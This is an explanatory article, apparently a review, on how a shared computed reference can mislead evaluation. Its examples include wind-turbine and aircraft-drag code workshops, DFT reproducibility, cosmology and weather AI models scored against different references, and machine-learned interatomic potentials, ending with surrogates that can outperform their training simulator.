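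The rear turbine's power is harder to predict because the codes must also predict the wind that reaches it. Power varies with the cube of wind speed, so a wake that is 5% too fast makes the predicted power about 16% too high. When the organisers added turbulence, the scatter in the rear turbine's power grew from about 15% at a spacing of 2.77 rotor diameters to more than 30% at 9 diameters.

Some of the improvement may reflect who took part and what they already knew. The first workshop, in 2011, drew 11 sets of predictions, and its results, for a very similar case, had been published by the time of the fourth. The inputs were also uncertain. Three laboratories had measured the lift of the blades' airfoil at the relevant Reynolds number, and the airfoil stalled at about 8 degrees in one set of data and at about 11 in the other two.

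A larger exercise used measurements made in Milan on a 1:75 model of a 10-megawatt turbine. In *OC6 project Phase III*, Bergua, Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared 54 computer models with these measurements. In steady wind, most of the computer models predicted a thrust (the downwind push on the rotor) within the range of two test campaigns, which differed by 7%. The two campaigns agreed well on torque, but most of the computer models underpredicted it. Fifty of the 54 used lift and drag tables, and the organisers had supplied the same tables to everyone. If those tables were slightly wrong for the spinning turbine model, nearly every prediction would share an error in torque, which would not add to the spread between predictions. Bergua and colleagues don't establish that this is the cause.

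The most recent of these comparisons includes no measurements. Boorsma, Schepers and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Simulations of Rotor Aerodynamics on the IEA Wind 15MW RWT*, collected results from 30 codes for a reference design with a rotor 242 metres across. The codes generally agreed well when the teams treated the blades as rigid, except near the hub, where the flow separates, but they disagreed when the blades could bend and twist. Even in a moderate wind of 7.5 metres per second, the tip twisted by around 2 degrees, and the predicted twist differed considerably between codes, which changed the angle at which the air met the blade and therefore the load.

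Turbulent wind introduced another source of disagreement. Boorsma and colleagues had several CFD codes carry the same turbulence towards where the rotor would stand, then fed each resulting wind into a single BEM code with the same rotor model. The fluctuation in the bending load at the blade root differed by more than 30% between the highest and lowest cases. To remove this effect, they gave all the simpler codes the same wind.

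The BEM codes still produced larger load fluctuations than the more detailed codes. If the detailed codes are right, BEM could overpredict fatigue by more than 10% in individual cases, though earlier work put the effect over a turbine's whole set of design loads at around 5%. But the detailed codes can't be assumed correct, because experimental validation by industry partners in the project did not support the overprediction. Boorsma and colleagues recommend a detailed validation exercise to settle the matter.

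The number of entries also overstates the number of independent predictions. Four of the 30 used the same rotor module, AeroDyn, and another four came from one institute's AeroModule. The simpler codes all used the same prescribed airfoil data.

### Two decades of aircraft drag

The AIAA drag prediction workshops follow one problem for longer. At the first, in 2001, 18 participants used 13 codes to submit 38 solutions for the same aircraft at the same lift. Morrison and colleagues give the spread in drag as 270 counts, compared with the industry's goal of one count. The scatter was much smaller at the second workshop, but stayed about the same as a percentage of total drag from then through the fourth.

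The spread fell again at the fifth workshop, in 2012, where the organisers gave everyone a common family of six grids, from 640,000 points to 138 million. In *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fifth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop*, Morrison analysed the submissions as an "N-version test", treating N separately written programs as a group and looking for outliers. The finer grids probably reduced the numerical error, but common grids can also reduce the spread without reducing the error, because teams that use the same cells have some numerical error in common, and that shared error cancels when their results are compared.

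The workshops began as code comparisons, but two of them included blind predictions. For the third, teams calculated the effect of a new fairing before anyone had tested it in a wind tunnel. For the fourth, the tunnel tests of the aircraft took place more than six months after the workshop.

For the seventh workshop, in June 2022, 18 teams submitted 33 solutions for NASA's Common Research Model. Tinoco and Keye, in *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model*, report good grid convergence in nearly all of them at a lift coefficient of 0.58, which is well above the design value of 0.50 but where the flow is still mostly attached. The solutions did not cluster by grid type or turbulence model. At higher angles of attack, the shock on the wing makes the flow separate, and the codes disagree. At 4.25 degrees, the solutions spanned 0.05 in lift coefficient and 0.043 in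 pitching moment coefficient, which measures how strongly the air turns the nose up or down. The pitching moment coefficient is only about 0.1 in size, and its behaviour at these angles matters for safety.

Tinoco and Keye then shifted each solution's curve so that they all passed through one measured point in attached flow. Up to a lift coefficient of about 0.57, the shifted curves were essentially identical, so the codes agreed on how lift and moment change with angle, even where their values differed.

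The most interesting result is an error the codes share. In the simulations, the rear of the outer wing carries more lift than it does in the wind tunnel. Tinoco and Keye show this excess for five treatments of turbulence, including an unsteady method that resolves some of the eddies. They rule out the wing's shape as the cause but have no explanation. The simulations leave out the mount that held the model in the tunnel, and Tinoco and Keye ask for a new study of its effects. Whatever the cause, comparing the solutions with each other would not have revealed the excess, because they all have it.

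The disagreement at high angles also remains unexplained. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 All-Hands Meeting and Mini Workshop 1* (2025) describes a working group looking for the source of the seventh workshop's scatter. The group switched from a whole aircraft to a two-dimensional airfoil and planned to use an even simpler airfoil to pinpoint the causes. AIAA scheduled the eighth workshop for June 2026.

### Fifteen codes, one approximation

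Materials scientists have achieved the closest agreement between codes. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of a material from the density of its electrons. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one ingredient, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the more complicated effects electrons have on one another. Practitioners use approximations, and a common choice for solids is PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof.

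Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in Density Functional Theory Calculations of Solids*, compared 15 codes, in 40 combinations of code and method, on crystals of 71 elements. Every calculation used PBE. For each crystal, each code calculated how the energy $E$ per atom changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. The difference between codes $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V_2 - V_1}\int_{V_1}^{V_2} \left[E_a(V) - E_b(V)\right]^2 dV},$$

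the root-mean-square gap between the two energy curves, after lining up their lowest points, over volumes within 6% of equilibrium. For most recent methods $\Delta$ was around 1 milli-electronvolt (meV) per atom. Some older methods differed by several times as much, mainly because of their pseudopotentials, which replace an atom's inner electrons with a simpler stand-in.

The agreement is impressive because the codes represent electrons in very different ways, but the predicted crystals are still the wrong size. For silicon, the codes give a lattice spacing of about 5.47 ångströms, while experiment gives about 5.43. *Error Estimates for Solid-State Density-Functional Theory Predictions* (2014), an earlier paper by Lejaeghere and colleagues, compared PBE with experiment using the same measure and found a gap of more than 20 meV per atom. The error from the shared approximation is therefore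 roughly twenty times the difference between good codes. A surrogate trained on PBE data learns to predict crystals that are slightly too large, whichever code produced the data.

In *How to Verify the Precision of Density-Functional-Theory Implementations* (2024), Bosoni, Beal and colleagues extended the test to 960 crystals, ten simple structures for each of the first 96 elements. They cross-checked two codes that treat every electron explicitly, and used the result as a reference to test and improve nine pseudopotential methods. They call agreement between codes "precision", which helps distinguish it from accuracy.

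### What a spread can and cannot reveal

Suppose several codes calculate the same quantity of interest. The error of code $i$ can be split into a part $b$ that all the codes share and a part $d_i$ of its own:

$$S_i - R = b + d_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_i - S_j = d_i - d_j.$$

The shared error cancels in every difference between codes, so comparing codes cannot measure it. If the shared error $b$ is 10 drag counts and the codes' own errors are typically 2, the solutions will scatter by about 2 counts, while a typical code is wrong by $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 10.2$. Averaging 20 such codes only reduces the typical error to $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2/20} \approx 10.01$. Morrison and colleagues accordingly warn that the mean of the workshop solutions is not necessarily a better estimate of the true solution.

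The shared part has several sources. Codes may share an assumption, as with PBE or an aircraft in open air, or input data, as with the lift tables in Milan. They may even share a module. Tuning is a less visible source. Modellers fit the constants of turbulence models to a small set of well-measured simple flows, so two models can agree on those flows because they were fitted to the same data. They can then be wrong in similar ways on other flows.

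Disagreement between codes is stronger evidence than agreement. If two codes give answers 270 counts apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 135 or more, whatever the true value is. The spread is therefore usually a lower bound on the error a user should allow for. It doesn't bound the error of every code, because one team's mistake can widen the spread without making the other teams' answers worse, and a good code can be compared with bad ones, as EllipSys3D was.

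Agreement between codes still rules out many errors. Two programs written separately, with different grids and numerical schemes, are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident. If they agree to within a count, a larger gap with experiment is unlikely to come from a mistyped coefficient or a badly coarse grid in one of them. The 2012 workshop found a participant's wall-distance mistake this way, and DFT developers have used such comparisons to improve their pseudopotentials. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop's *Fixed-Grid Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) Technical Focus Group (TFG)* (2024) examined whether different solvers with the same turbulence model agree once their grids are fine enough, a question that only a code comparison can answer.

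Comparisons can also reveal missing physics. Bergua and colleagues included cases with no experimental data, in which the rotor speed or blade angle changed as a floating turbine moved. Some models assumed that the wake adjusts instantly. Their load swings were 9% smaller than those of the other models when the rotor speed varied and 18% larger when the blade angle varied. A real wake is known to take time to respond, so it is reasonable here to trust the models that include the delay.

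Separately written programs are not fully independent, however. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program from one specification and ran a million tests on each version. The programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Simulation codes have more in common than those programs did, since their developers read the same papers and check their work against each other's results. For this reason, Morrison and colleagues do not count code comparison as verification. Exact and manufactured solutions test a code against an answer that does not come from another code.

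### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Machine learning has its own version of the code comparison. A researcher trains a network on simulator A and tests it on simulator B. For a surrogate with prediction $M$, the score on B mixes two errors:

$$M - S_B = (M - S_A) + (S_A - S_B).$$

If the surrogate predicts 261 counts, simulator A gives 262 and simulator B gives 255, the surrogate is 6 counts away from B. The simulators differ by 7 counts, and the surrogate's error of −1 relative to A offsets one of those counts. A poor score on B therefore doesn't mean that the surrogate learned badly, but it does reveal an uncertainty that a test on A alone would have missed.

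Cosmologists have done this kind of testing on a large scale, with networks that run in the opposite direction. These networks take a simulated universe and estimate the settings that produced it, such as $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and $\sigma_8$, which measures how clumpy the matter is. The correct answers are known exactly because researchers chose the settings for each simulation.

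*The CAMELS Project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with Machine Learning Simulations), a collection of thousands of simulated universes, each a box about 120 million light-years across. The simulations can't resolve individual stars or black holes, so they use recipes for how stars form and how exploding stars and black holes heat the gas. The two original suites, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, use different codes and different recipes, and later suites, including Astrid, Magneticum and SWIFT-EAGLE, added more of both. The strength of the recipes also varies within the main suites, so a network trained on one of them has to cope with some uncertainty about astrophysics even before it is tested on another code.

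In *Cosmology with One Galaxy?* (2022), Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks on the properties of single galaxies, such as stellar mass and heavy-element content. The networks could estimate $\Omega_m$ to about 10% within the suite they were trained on, but were unreliable on the other. In *Cosmology with One Galaxy? The ASTRID Model and Robustness* (2023), Echeverri-Rojas and colleagues repeated the work with more suites. Their networks did well on a large fraction of the galaxies from other codes but failed badly on a small fraction. Removing these outliers improved accuracy considerably, but for a real galaxy nobody would have the right answer to check whether the network had failed.

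Other groups used many galaxies at once. In *Learning Cosmology and Clustering with Cosmic Graphs*, Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro (2022) gave a network the positions of about 1,000 galaxies, with and without their internal properties. In *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies*, De Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023) used positions and velocities along one direction, and trained on Astrid. *Robust Marginalization of Baryonic Effects for Cosmological Inference at the Field Level*, by Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2021), instead used maps of all the mass in a slice of the box, including dark matter.

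| What the network receives | Error within the training suite | On other suites |
|---|---|---|
| Internal properties of one galaxy | $\Omega_m$: about 10% | Unreliable, with some dramatic failures |
| Positions of about 1,000 galaxies | $\Omega_m$: 12–13% | Less accurate |
| Positions plus stellar mass, heavy elements and size | $\Omega_m$: 4–8% | Less accurate |
| Positions and velocities | $\Omega_m$: about 12% | Similar, across five suites |
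| Map of total mass | $\Omega_m$: about 4%; $\sigma_8$: about 2.5% | Similar |

Among the networks that work from galaxies, the one with the best score in its own suite did not transfer best. Stellar masses and heavy elements depend strongly on the recipes, so a network can use them to reach an error of 4–8% by learning how one simulator makes galaxies. Velocities depend mostly on gravity, which the suites treat in the same way. De Santi and colleagues suggest that their network learned a physical relation that doesn't depend on how galaxies form. The mass maps are both accurate and transferable, but telescopes can't photograph dark matter, so astronomers have to infer it from how its gravity bends light.

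Different suites can still share errors. All of them assume cold dark matter and the standard theory of gravity, and the developers of IllustrisTNG and SIMBA both adjusted their standard recipes to match the observed numbers of galaxies of different masses. A network that works on five suites has passed a much harder test than one that works on a single suite, but it could still fail on real galaxies if all five suites are wrong in the same way.

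Simulated catalogues are also cleaner than real ones. In a follow-up, *Field-level Simulation-based Inference with Galaxy Catalogs*, de Santi and colleagues masked parts of the simulated sky, added errors to the velocities and selected galaxies more as a survey would. The networks became less precise and failed on more of the catalogues, but they still performed well on over 90%.

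## Does the choice of reference change which model looks best?

The choice of reference often changes which model looks best when the models perform similarly. Every reference has errors, and a model trained on a reference reproduces some of them. These shared errors cancel when the model is scored against that reference, so it scores better than it would against an independent one. Weather forecasting and materials science provide good evidence, because researchers in both fields have scored the same models against computed and measured references.

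### Weather forecasts

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by fitting a forecast model to past observations. ECMWF runs a short forecast from its estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, then shifts the forecast towards new measurements from stations, aircraft, balloons and satellites, giving more weight to sources with smaller expected errors. The corrected state, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next short forecast. ERA5 has a value for every grid cell at every hour, but where measurements are sparse, the value comes mostly from the forecast model.

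ECMWF also makes an operational analysis, from which its real forecasts start. In 2022 this analysis came from a much newer version of the model, on a grid of about 9 kilometres, while ERA5 uses one older version at about 31 kilometres throughout. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored the same 48-hour forecasts for land areas in 2020 against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. One set of forecasts came from HRES, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model, and the others from three AI models trained on ERA5. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

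| | Temperature (°C), against ERA5 | Temperature (°C), against operational analysis | Wind (m/s), against ERA5 | Wind (m/s), against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

HRES is the worst of the four against ERA5 and the best against the operational analysis, for both temperature and wind. It starts from the operational analysis and uses the same family of model, so after two days its forecasts probably still have many of that analysis's biases. The AI models have ERA5's biases instead. Among the AI models, Pangu-Weather has the worst temperature forecasts against ERA5 and the best against the operational analysis, but the wind ranking is the same against both.

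Ensembles, sets of forecasts that give a range of outcomes, show the same effect. In the 2022 data, all four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested predicted temperature better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble when ERA5 was the reference. When the operational analysis was the reference, the three that had trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it had errors 43% to 61% larger than the physics-based ensemble's at 48 hours. The fourth, Google's WeatherNext 2, had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis and started its forecasts from it, and its errors were 31% smaller than the physics-based ensemble's. The models also differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

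*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, because it includes two versions of Google's GenCast in a comparison of extreme heat forecasts. The version trained on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models against the operational analysis. The version that ran on operational data clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against the operational analysis and had mixed results against ERA5. The two versions forecast different years, 2020 and 2022, which may also have affected the comparison.

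Since results differed between the two analyses, Wessel and colleagues turned to temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these readings, the operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 both beat the physics-based ensemble, by 7% to 19% for record heat and by less for milder extremes. The stations aren't fully independent, because ECMWF feeds their readings into both analyses, but neither AI model trained on them directly. Wessel and colleagues also used a score that treats the disagreement between the analyses as random misclassification, and the AI models beat the ensemble whichever analysis was taken as the truth. But the disagreement is partly systematic, so a correction for random errors may not remove it. It is large in mountains, for example, where the other analysis has a finer grid and shows temperature differences that ERA5 smooths out.

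Forecast errors are usually larger when measured against stations than against an analysis. In *MAUSAM*, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) tested seven AI models over India and found errors 15% to 45% larger against 458 stations than against ERA5. Every model scored best against ERA5 except Microsoft's Aurora, which had trained on output from many different models and scored best against ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts.

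Not all of the extra error comes from the forecasts. *WeatherReal* (2024) points out that a reanalysis value near the ground is an average over a grid cell, while a station measures one spot. If a cell contains both a mountain and a valley, even a perfect forecast of its average temperature would not match a thermometer in the valley.

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) reports a wind-speed RMSE of 2.89 metres per second for the physics-based model HRES, compared with 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3, both AI models, at 12 stations among the region's fjords. HRES leads by only about 2%, and all three forecasts badly underestimate strong winds. The study also used a single random forecast from FourCastNet 3, and such a forecast usually has a higher RMSE than the average of an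 ensemble. The test supports the paper's conclusion that the AI models have become competitive, but it is weak evidence for ranking the three.

Weather centres have long scored forecasts against both analyses and observations. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023), an early call to test AI forecasts against stations, notes that ECMWF's scorecards include both. AI developers now do this as well. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor and ECMWF's AI ensemble on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. It scores surface forecasts against the operational analysis and stations, and rain forecasts against radar and gauges. The new model beat ECMWF's AI ensemble on the analysis, the stations and the gauges. Six weeks is a short test, but a lead against several references is unlikely to come from biases that the model shares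 with one of them.

### Potentials for materials

An interatomic potential is a function that computes the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom, so a program can use the potential to simulate how atoms move or calculate how much a crystal resists squeezing. A machine-learned potential is trained to approximate density functional theory (DFT) calculations. Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table.

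The comparison of DFT codes showed that the approximation they share causes far more error than the differences between them. Most training data use the PBE approximation, which makes crystals too soft and slightly too large. Developers have begun to use r²SCAN, a newer approximation that is usually more accurate for solids.

A potential's error against experiment combines its emulation error, measured against DFT, with DFT's own error. The table lists all three errors for adsorption energy (how strongly a molecule sticks to a surface), surface energy (the energy needed to create a surface) and formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). Most of the figures come from *MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten universal potentials. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) provides DFT's error for formation energies, and *Matlantis-PFP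 v8* (2026) compares a commercial potential with measured surface energies.

| | Potential against DFT | DFT against experiment | Potential against experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adsorption energy, PBE (eV) | 0.24–0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41–0.49 |
| Adsorption energy, r²SCAN (eV) | 0.26–0.39 | 0.32 | 0.46–0.73 |
| Surface energy, PBE (J/m²) | 0.12–0.25 (other potentials) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Formation energy, PBE (meV per atom) | 53–78 | 164 | typically 10% too weak |
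| Formation energy, r²SCAN (meV per atom) | 44–62 | 87 | typically within 7% |

The materials differ from column to column, so the rows are only a rough guide. For surface energy, the potential is hardly worse than PBE itself, so nearly all of its error comes from the theory. For PBE formation energies, the theory's error is two to three times the potential's error against the theory. The two errors are closer with r²SCAN, because the theory has improved more than the potentials have. For adsorption, r²SCAN is closer to experiment than PBE, but the potentials trained on it are no closer than those trained on PBE, mainly because they do badly on weakly bound molecules.

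When models are judged against experiment, the training data can matter more than the network design. Liu and colleagues compared the potentials with measurements of eight bulk properties. On average, those trained on PBE overestimated thermal expansion by 19% and underestimated thermal conductivity by 22%, while those trained on r²SCAN were within 7% on all eight properties. Three network designs had both a PBE version and an r²SCAN version. For one of them, TensorNet, the error in thermal conductivity was −30% with PBE and −2% with r²SCAN.

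A test against PBE could not have shown this improvement, because it would have penalised the r²SCAN versions for differing from PBE even where they were closer to experiment. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each potential only with DFT data that use the same approximation. This is a fair test of how well each potential emulates its DFT reference, but it can't show whether a PBE potential or an r²SCAN one is better.

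Even a change of settings within PBE can remove one model's advantage over another. One group of potentials had formation-energy errors of 30 to 35 meV per atom against an older set of PBE calculations, while two potentials trained on a newer dataset had errors of 53 and 56 meV per atom against calculations with finer settings. When Liu and colleagues scored both groups against the finer calculations, the first group's errors rose to between 48 and 56 meV per atom, similar to those of the other two potentials.

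Which potential looks best can also depend on which measured property is the reference. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested six universal potentials on about 1,500 minerals. Orb completed every simulation and predicted density well compared with the other potentials, but its errors on elastic constants, which describe stiffness, were consistently above 80%. Three of the others had errors of 20% to 25% on the easiest of these constants. PBE can't explain most of Orb's error, since the PBE-trained potentials in Liu and colleagues' test were only about 13% too soft. Mannan and colleagues suggest the cause is that Orb predicts forces directly instead of calculating them from an energy.

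None of the potentials predicted density to within the 2% to 3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable. PBE explains part of this. Liu and colleagues found that PBE-trained potentials make crystals 1% too long in each direction on average, which makes the density about 3% too low. A potential that copied PBE perfectly would therefore be at the edge of the tolerance.

Changing the reference can also shift the rankings only mildly. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Han and Cheng, 2025) first scored 12 potentials on the vibrations of 4,869 crystals, with DFT as the reference. The leaders were ORB v3 (a later version of Orb) and versions of SevenNet and GRACE. The paper then compared the potentials' predictions with vibrations measured by neutron scattering on ten materials. ORB v3 stayed near the top and was joined by MatterSim, which had been just behind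 the leaders. This second ranking is less firm because it covers few materials and relies largely on comparing plots by eye. For the drug remdesivir, DFT itself did not reproduce all the measured peaks.

### The case for and against a computed reference

A computed reference is complete. ERA5 has a temperature for every patch of ocean, where weather stations are rare, and a DFT code can compute the energy of a crystal that nobody has made. It also has no measurement noise, so it takes few test cases to detect a small difference between two surrogates. Measurements can also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that AI models predicted slightly more monsoon rain than gauges recorded, and they suspect the gauges missed some.

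A computed reference is enough for some questions. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) tests whether existing models lose skill when they calculate with 16-bit numbers, which take less computing power, instead of 32-bit numbers. The test starts every forecast from ERA5 and scores it against ERA5. This may put one model at a slight disadvantage, because its developers last tuned it on operational analyses, but it affects the 16-bit and 32-bit versions alike, and the test only compares those two versions.

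A shared reference can also make a comparison fairer. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), which compares AI weather and climate models, requires the AI part of every entry to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and scores all entries against ERA5. No entrant gains by having trained on data closer to the reference. The organisers acknowledge that observations only weakly constrain some parts of ERA5, including surface rainfall and some climate trends, so a good score on those parts may be weak evidence that a model matches the real climate.

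The main objection to a computed reference is that it rewards a model for copying the reference's errors, but the reference can also be too easy to match. *HealDA* (2026) examines references that are analyses made by machine learning, which tend to be blurry. A smooth forecast has small errors against a smooth reference, even if both miss the sharp features of the real weather. In the paper's experiments, scoring forecasts against their own blurry analysis made them look as skilful as forecasts issued 12 to 24 hours later, an advantage about as large as the differences developers report between competing systems. The paper recommends a common reference that doesn't come from machine learning, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations.

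A test on simulated data can still be a useful first step. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon forecast the volume of goods arriving at a retailer's warehouses after the retailer adopts a new ordering policy. No real data exist for an unused policy, so they simulated it and trained a forecaster on the results. On held-out simulated weeks, the forecaster's average error was 9% to 12%. They call this test a "sanity check", because it shows only that a network can learn the simulated pattern.

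They then scored the forecaster on real data from two past policy changes. The table compares it with the same network trained on real data from earlier policies. The ranges cover forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead.

| | First policy (about 20,000 products, one year) | Second policy (about 100,000 products, three months) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulation | 12–15% | 9–15% |
| Trained on older real data | 15–16% | 25–28% |
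| The simulator itself, given the real demand | 13% | 12% |

Training on the simulation worked better for both policies, and the forecaster was about as accurate as its simulator. For the first policy, the advantage was small compared with the uncertainty. At two weeks ahead, the errors were 11.7% and 14.8%, each uncertain by about 3 points. For the second, the advantage was large, probably because the new policy differed more from the old ones. A simulated test could not have shown which training data to use, because it would have favoured the network trained on the simulation.

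The simulated test did give some guidance on the design of the network. Wang and colleagues compared a version that forecasts the total directly with one that adds up forecasts for each product. For the second policy, the direct version was better on simulated data at every horizon beyond one week. It was also better on real data, by a wider margin. At three weeks, the direct version's error was 11.9% on simulated data, compared with 14.0% for the summed version. On real data, the errors were 9.4% and 20.1%.

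### When a ranking survives a change of reference

Let $M$ be a model's prediction and let $A$ and $B$ be two references. As with two simulators, the error against $B$ is

$$M - B = (M - A) + (A - B).$$

Let $D$ be the root-mean-square difference between references $A$ and $B$, which is the same for every model. A model's RMSE against $B$ can differ from its RMSE against $A$ by at most $D$. In the worst case, switching from $A$ to $B$ raises the leading model's RMSE by $D$ and lowers its rival's by $D$, so a lead of more than $2D$ can't be reversed. If $B$ is the real world, $D$ is $A$'s error, and a lead against $A$ is certain to hold in the real world if it is more than twice that error.

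In the temperature table, HRES's error changed by 0.65 degrees when the reference changed, so $D$ must be at least 0.65. The rule therefore cannot guarantee that a lead smaller than 1.3 degrees will hold under both references. The AI models led HRES by 0.5 to 0.6 degrees against ERA5, and HRES led them against the other reference.

Many smaller leads survive anyway, and squaring the error shows why:

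$$\text{MSE}_B = \text{MSE}_A + 2\,\overline{(M-A)(A-B)} + D^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and the bar means an average over all test cases. Since $D^2$ is the same for every model, only the middle term can change the order. It depends on whether a model's errors follow the disagreement between the references. If two models trained on the same data, their middle terms are likely to be similar. This probably explains why the wind ranking of the three AI models held, even though FuXi led GraphCast by only 0.02 metres per second. If one model learned from $A$ and the other from $B$, the middle terms can differ greatly, and a much larger lead can vanish.

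Part of the disagreement between references is often a steady offset, such as one analysis being warmer than the other over the same mountains every day. Refitting each forecast to the reference before scoring removes much of this offset. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score that includes such a refit, which may be one reason its results were broadly the same with ERA5 and the operational analysis. This score measures how much useful information a forecast contains, and a user who can't correct the forecast would see larger errors.

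The gap between models can also be too wide for the choice of reference to reverse it. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) scores weather models on the physical structure of extreme events, and higher scores are better. Against ERA5, the US physics-based model GFS scored 26.8, and the AI models scored between 35.5 and 46.0. Against its own analyses, GFS scored 30.3, still well below the lowest AI score. The AI models also started their forecasts from ERA5, an advantage that rescoring GFS doesn't remove, but the choice of reference alone doesn't explain the gap.

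In materials science, four of the potentials Liu and colleagues tested had been trained on data that add a correction to certain metals, but only in compounds with oxygen or fluorine. Their adsorption energies for oxygen-containing molecules on those metals were wrong by 3 to 6 eV, while potentials trained on uncorrected data had much smaller errors. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the reference with the correction included, the errors were still 2.6 to 5.3 eV. PBE's own error for adsorption is about 0.36 eV, so no reasonable choice of reference would make these potentials look accurate. For formation energies, a lead of 20 meV per atom against PBE is small beside PBE's own error of 164 meV per atom. The leading potential is the one that matches PBE best, and the order against experiment could easily be different.

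## Can a model be more accurate than the simulation that trained it?

A surrogate can be more accurate than the simulator that trained it. People who build surrogates usually assume otherwise, because training pushes the surrogate's output towards the simulator's and gives it no other information about the system. But the surrogate's total error is the sum of its emulation error and the simulator's error, $M - R = (M - S) + (S - R)$, so the surrogate beats the simulator whenever its emulation error offsets part of the simulator's error. This happened by luck at a few angles of attack in Kirsch and colleagues' airfoil study. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) showed that the offset can also be systematic, though only in limited conditions.

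They start a surrogate and its training simulator from the same state, run both for $t$ steps, and compare each result with that of a much more accurate solver for the same equation. If $M_t$, $S_t$ and $H_t$ are the outputs of the surrogate, the simulator and the better solver, the superiority ratio is

$$\xi_t = \frac{\text{average size of } (M_t - H_t)}{\text{average size of } (S_t - H_t)}.$$

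If the surrogate's error is 6% and the simulator's is 8%, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the surrogate is more accurate than the simulator that trained it.

### Why a simpler formula can smear a wave less

The advection equation, $\partial u/\partial t + c\,\partial u/\partial x = 0$, describes something carried along at a constant speed $c$, such as dye in a steady stream. In the exact solution, the pattern moves without changing shape.

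Koehler and Thuerey generate training data with an implicit upwind scheme. It calculates each cell's new value from the new value of the cell upstream:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = u_i^{\text{old}} - C\left(u_i^{\text{new}} - u_{i-1}^{\text{new}}\right).$$

Here $C$, the Courant number, is the number of cells the pattern crosses in one step. The upstream cell's new value depends on the new value of the cell beyond it, and so on, so each new value is a blend of the cell's own old value and those of every cell upstream. With $C = 0.5$ the weights are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. The pattern should shift by half a cell without changing shape. Blending shifts it by roughly that much, but also flattens the peaks and fills in the troughs. Engineers accept this smearing because implicit schemes remain stable with large time steps.

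The surrogate is a much simpler formula, which blends only a cell and its upstream neighbour:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = a\,u_i^{\text{old}} + b\,u_{i-1}^{\text{old}}.$$

Training fits $a$ and $b$ to waves of a single wavelength. Each formula only shifts a pure wave and changes its height. Two numbers are enough to match both changes, so the surrogate copies the scheme exactly at the training wavelength. With $C = 0.5$ and a training wavelength of 20 cells, the fit gives $a \approx 0.511$ and $b \approx 0.466$. The table shows how much of a wave's height remains after one step. The exact answer is always 100%.

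| Wavelength (cells) | Implicit scheme | Surrogate | Superiority ratio for height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 2.8 |
| 20 (training) | 96.5% | 96.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 88.2% | 92.9% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 70.1% | 79.1% | 0.70 |

The surrogate is more accurate than the scheme on waves shorter than the training wave. At a wavelength of 10 cells, it moves the wave by 0.48 of a cell, which is closer to the exact 0.5 than the scheme's 0.42. The scheme makes only a small error on long waves, so fitting the surrogate to them gives sensible values of $a$ and $b$. The surrogate then can't reproduce the scheme's heavy smearing of short waves, because its formula blends only two cells.

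The model does worse than the scheme on waves longer than the training wave. Since $a + b$ is about 0.977, the model shrinks a flat pattern by 2.3% at every step, while the scheme leaves it unchanged.

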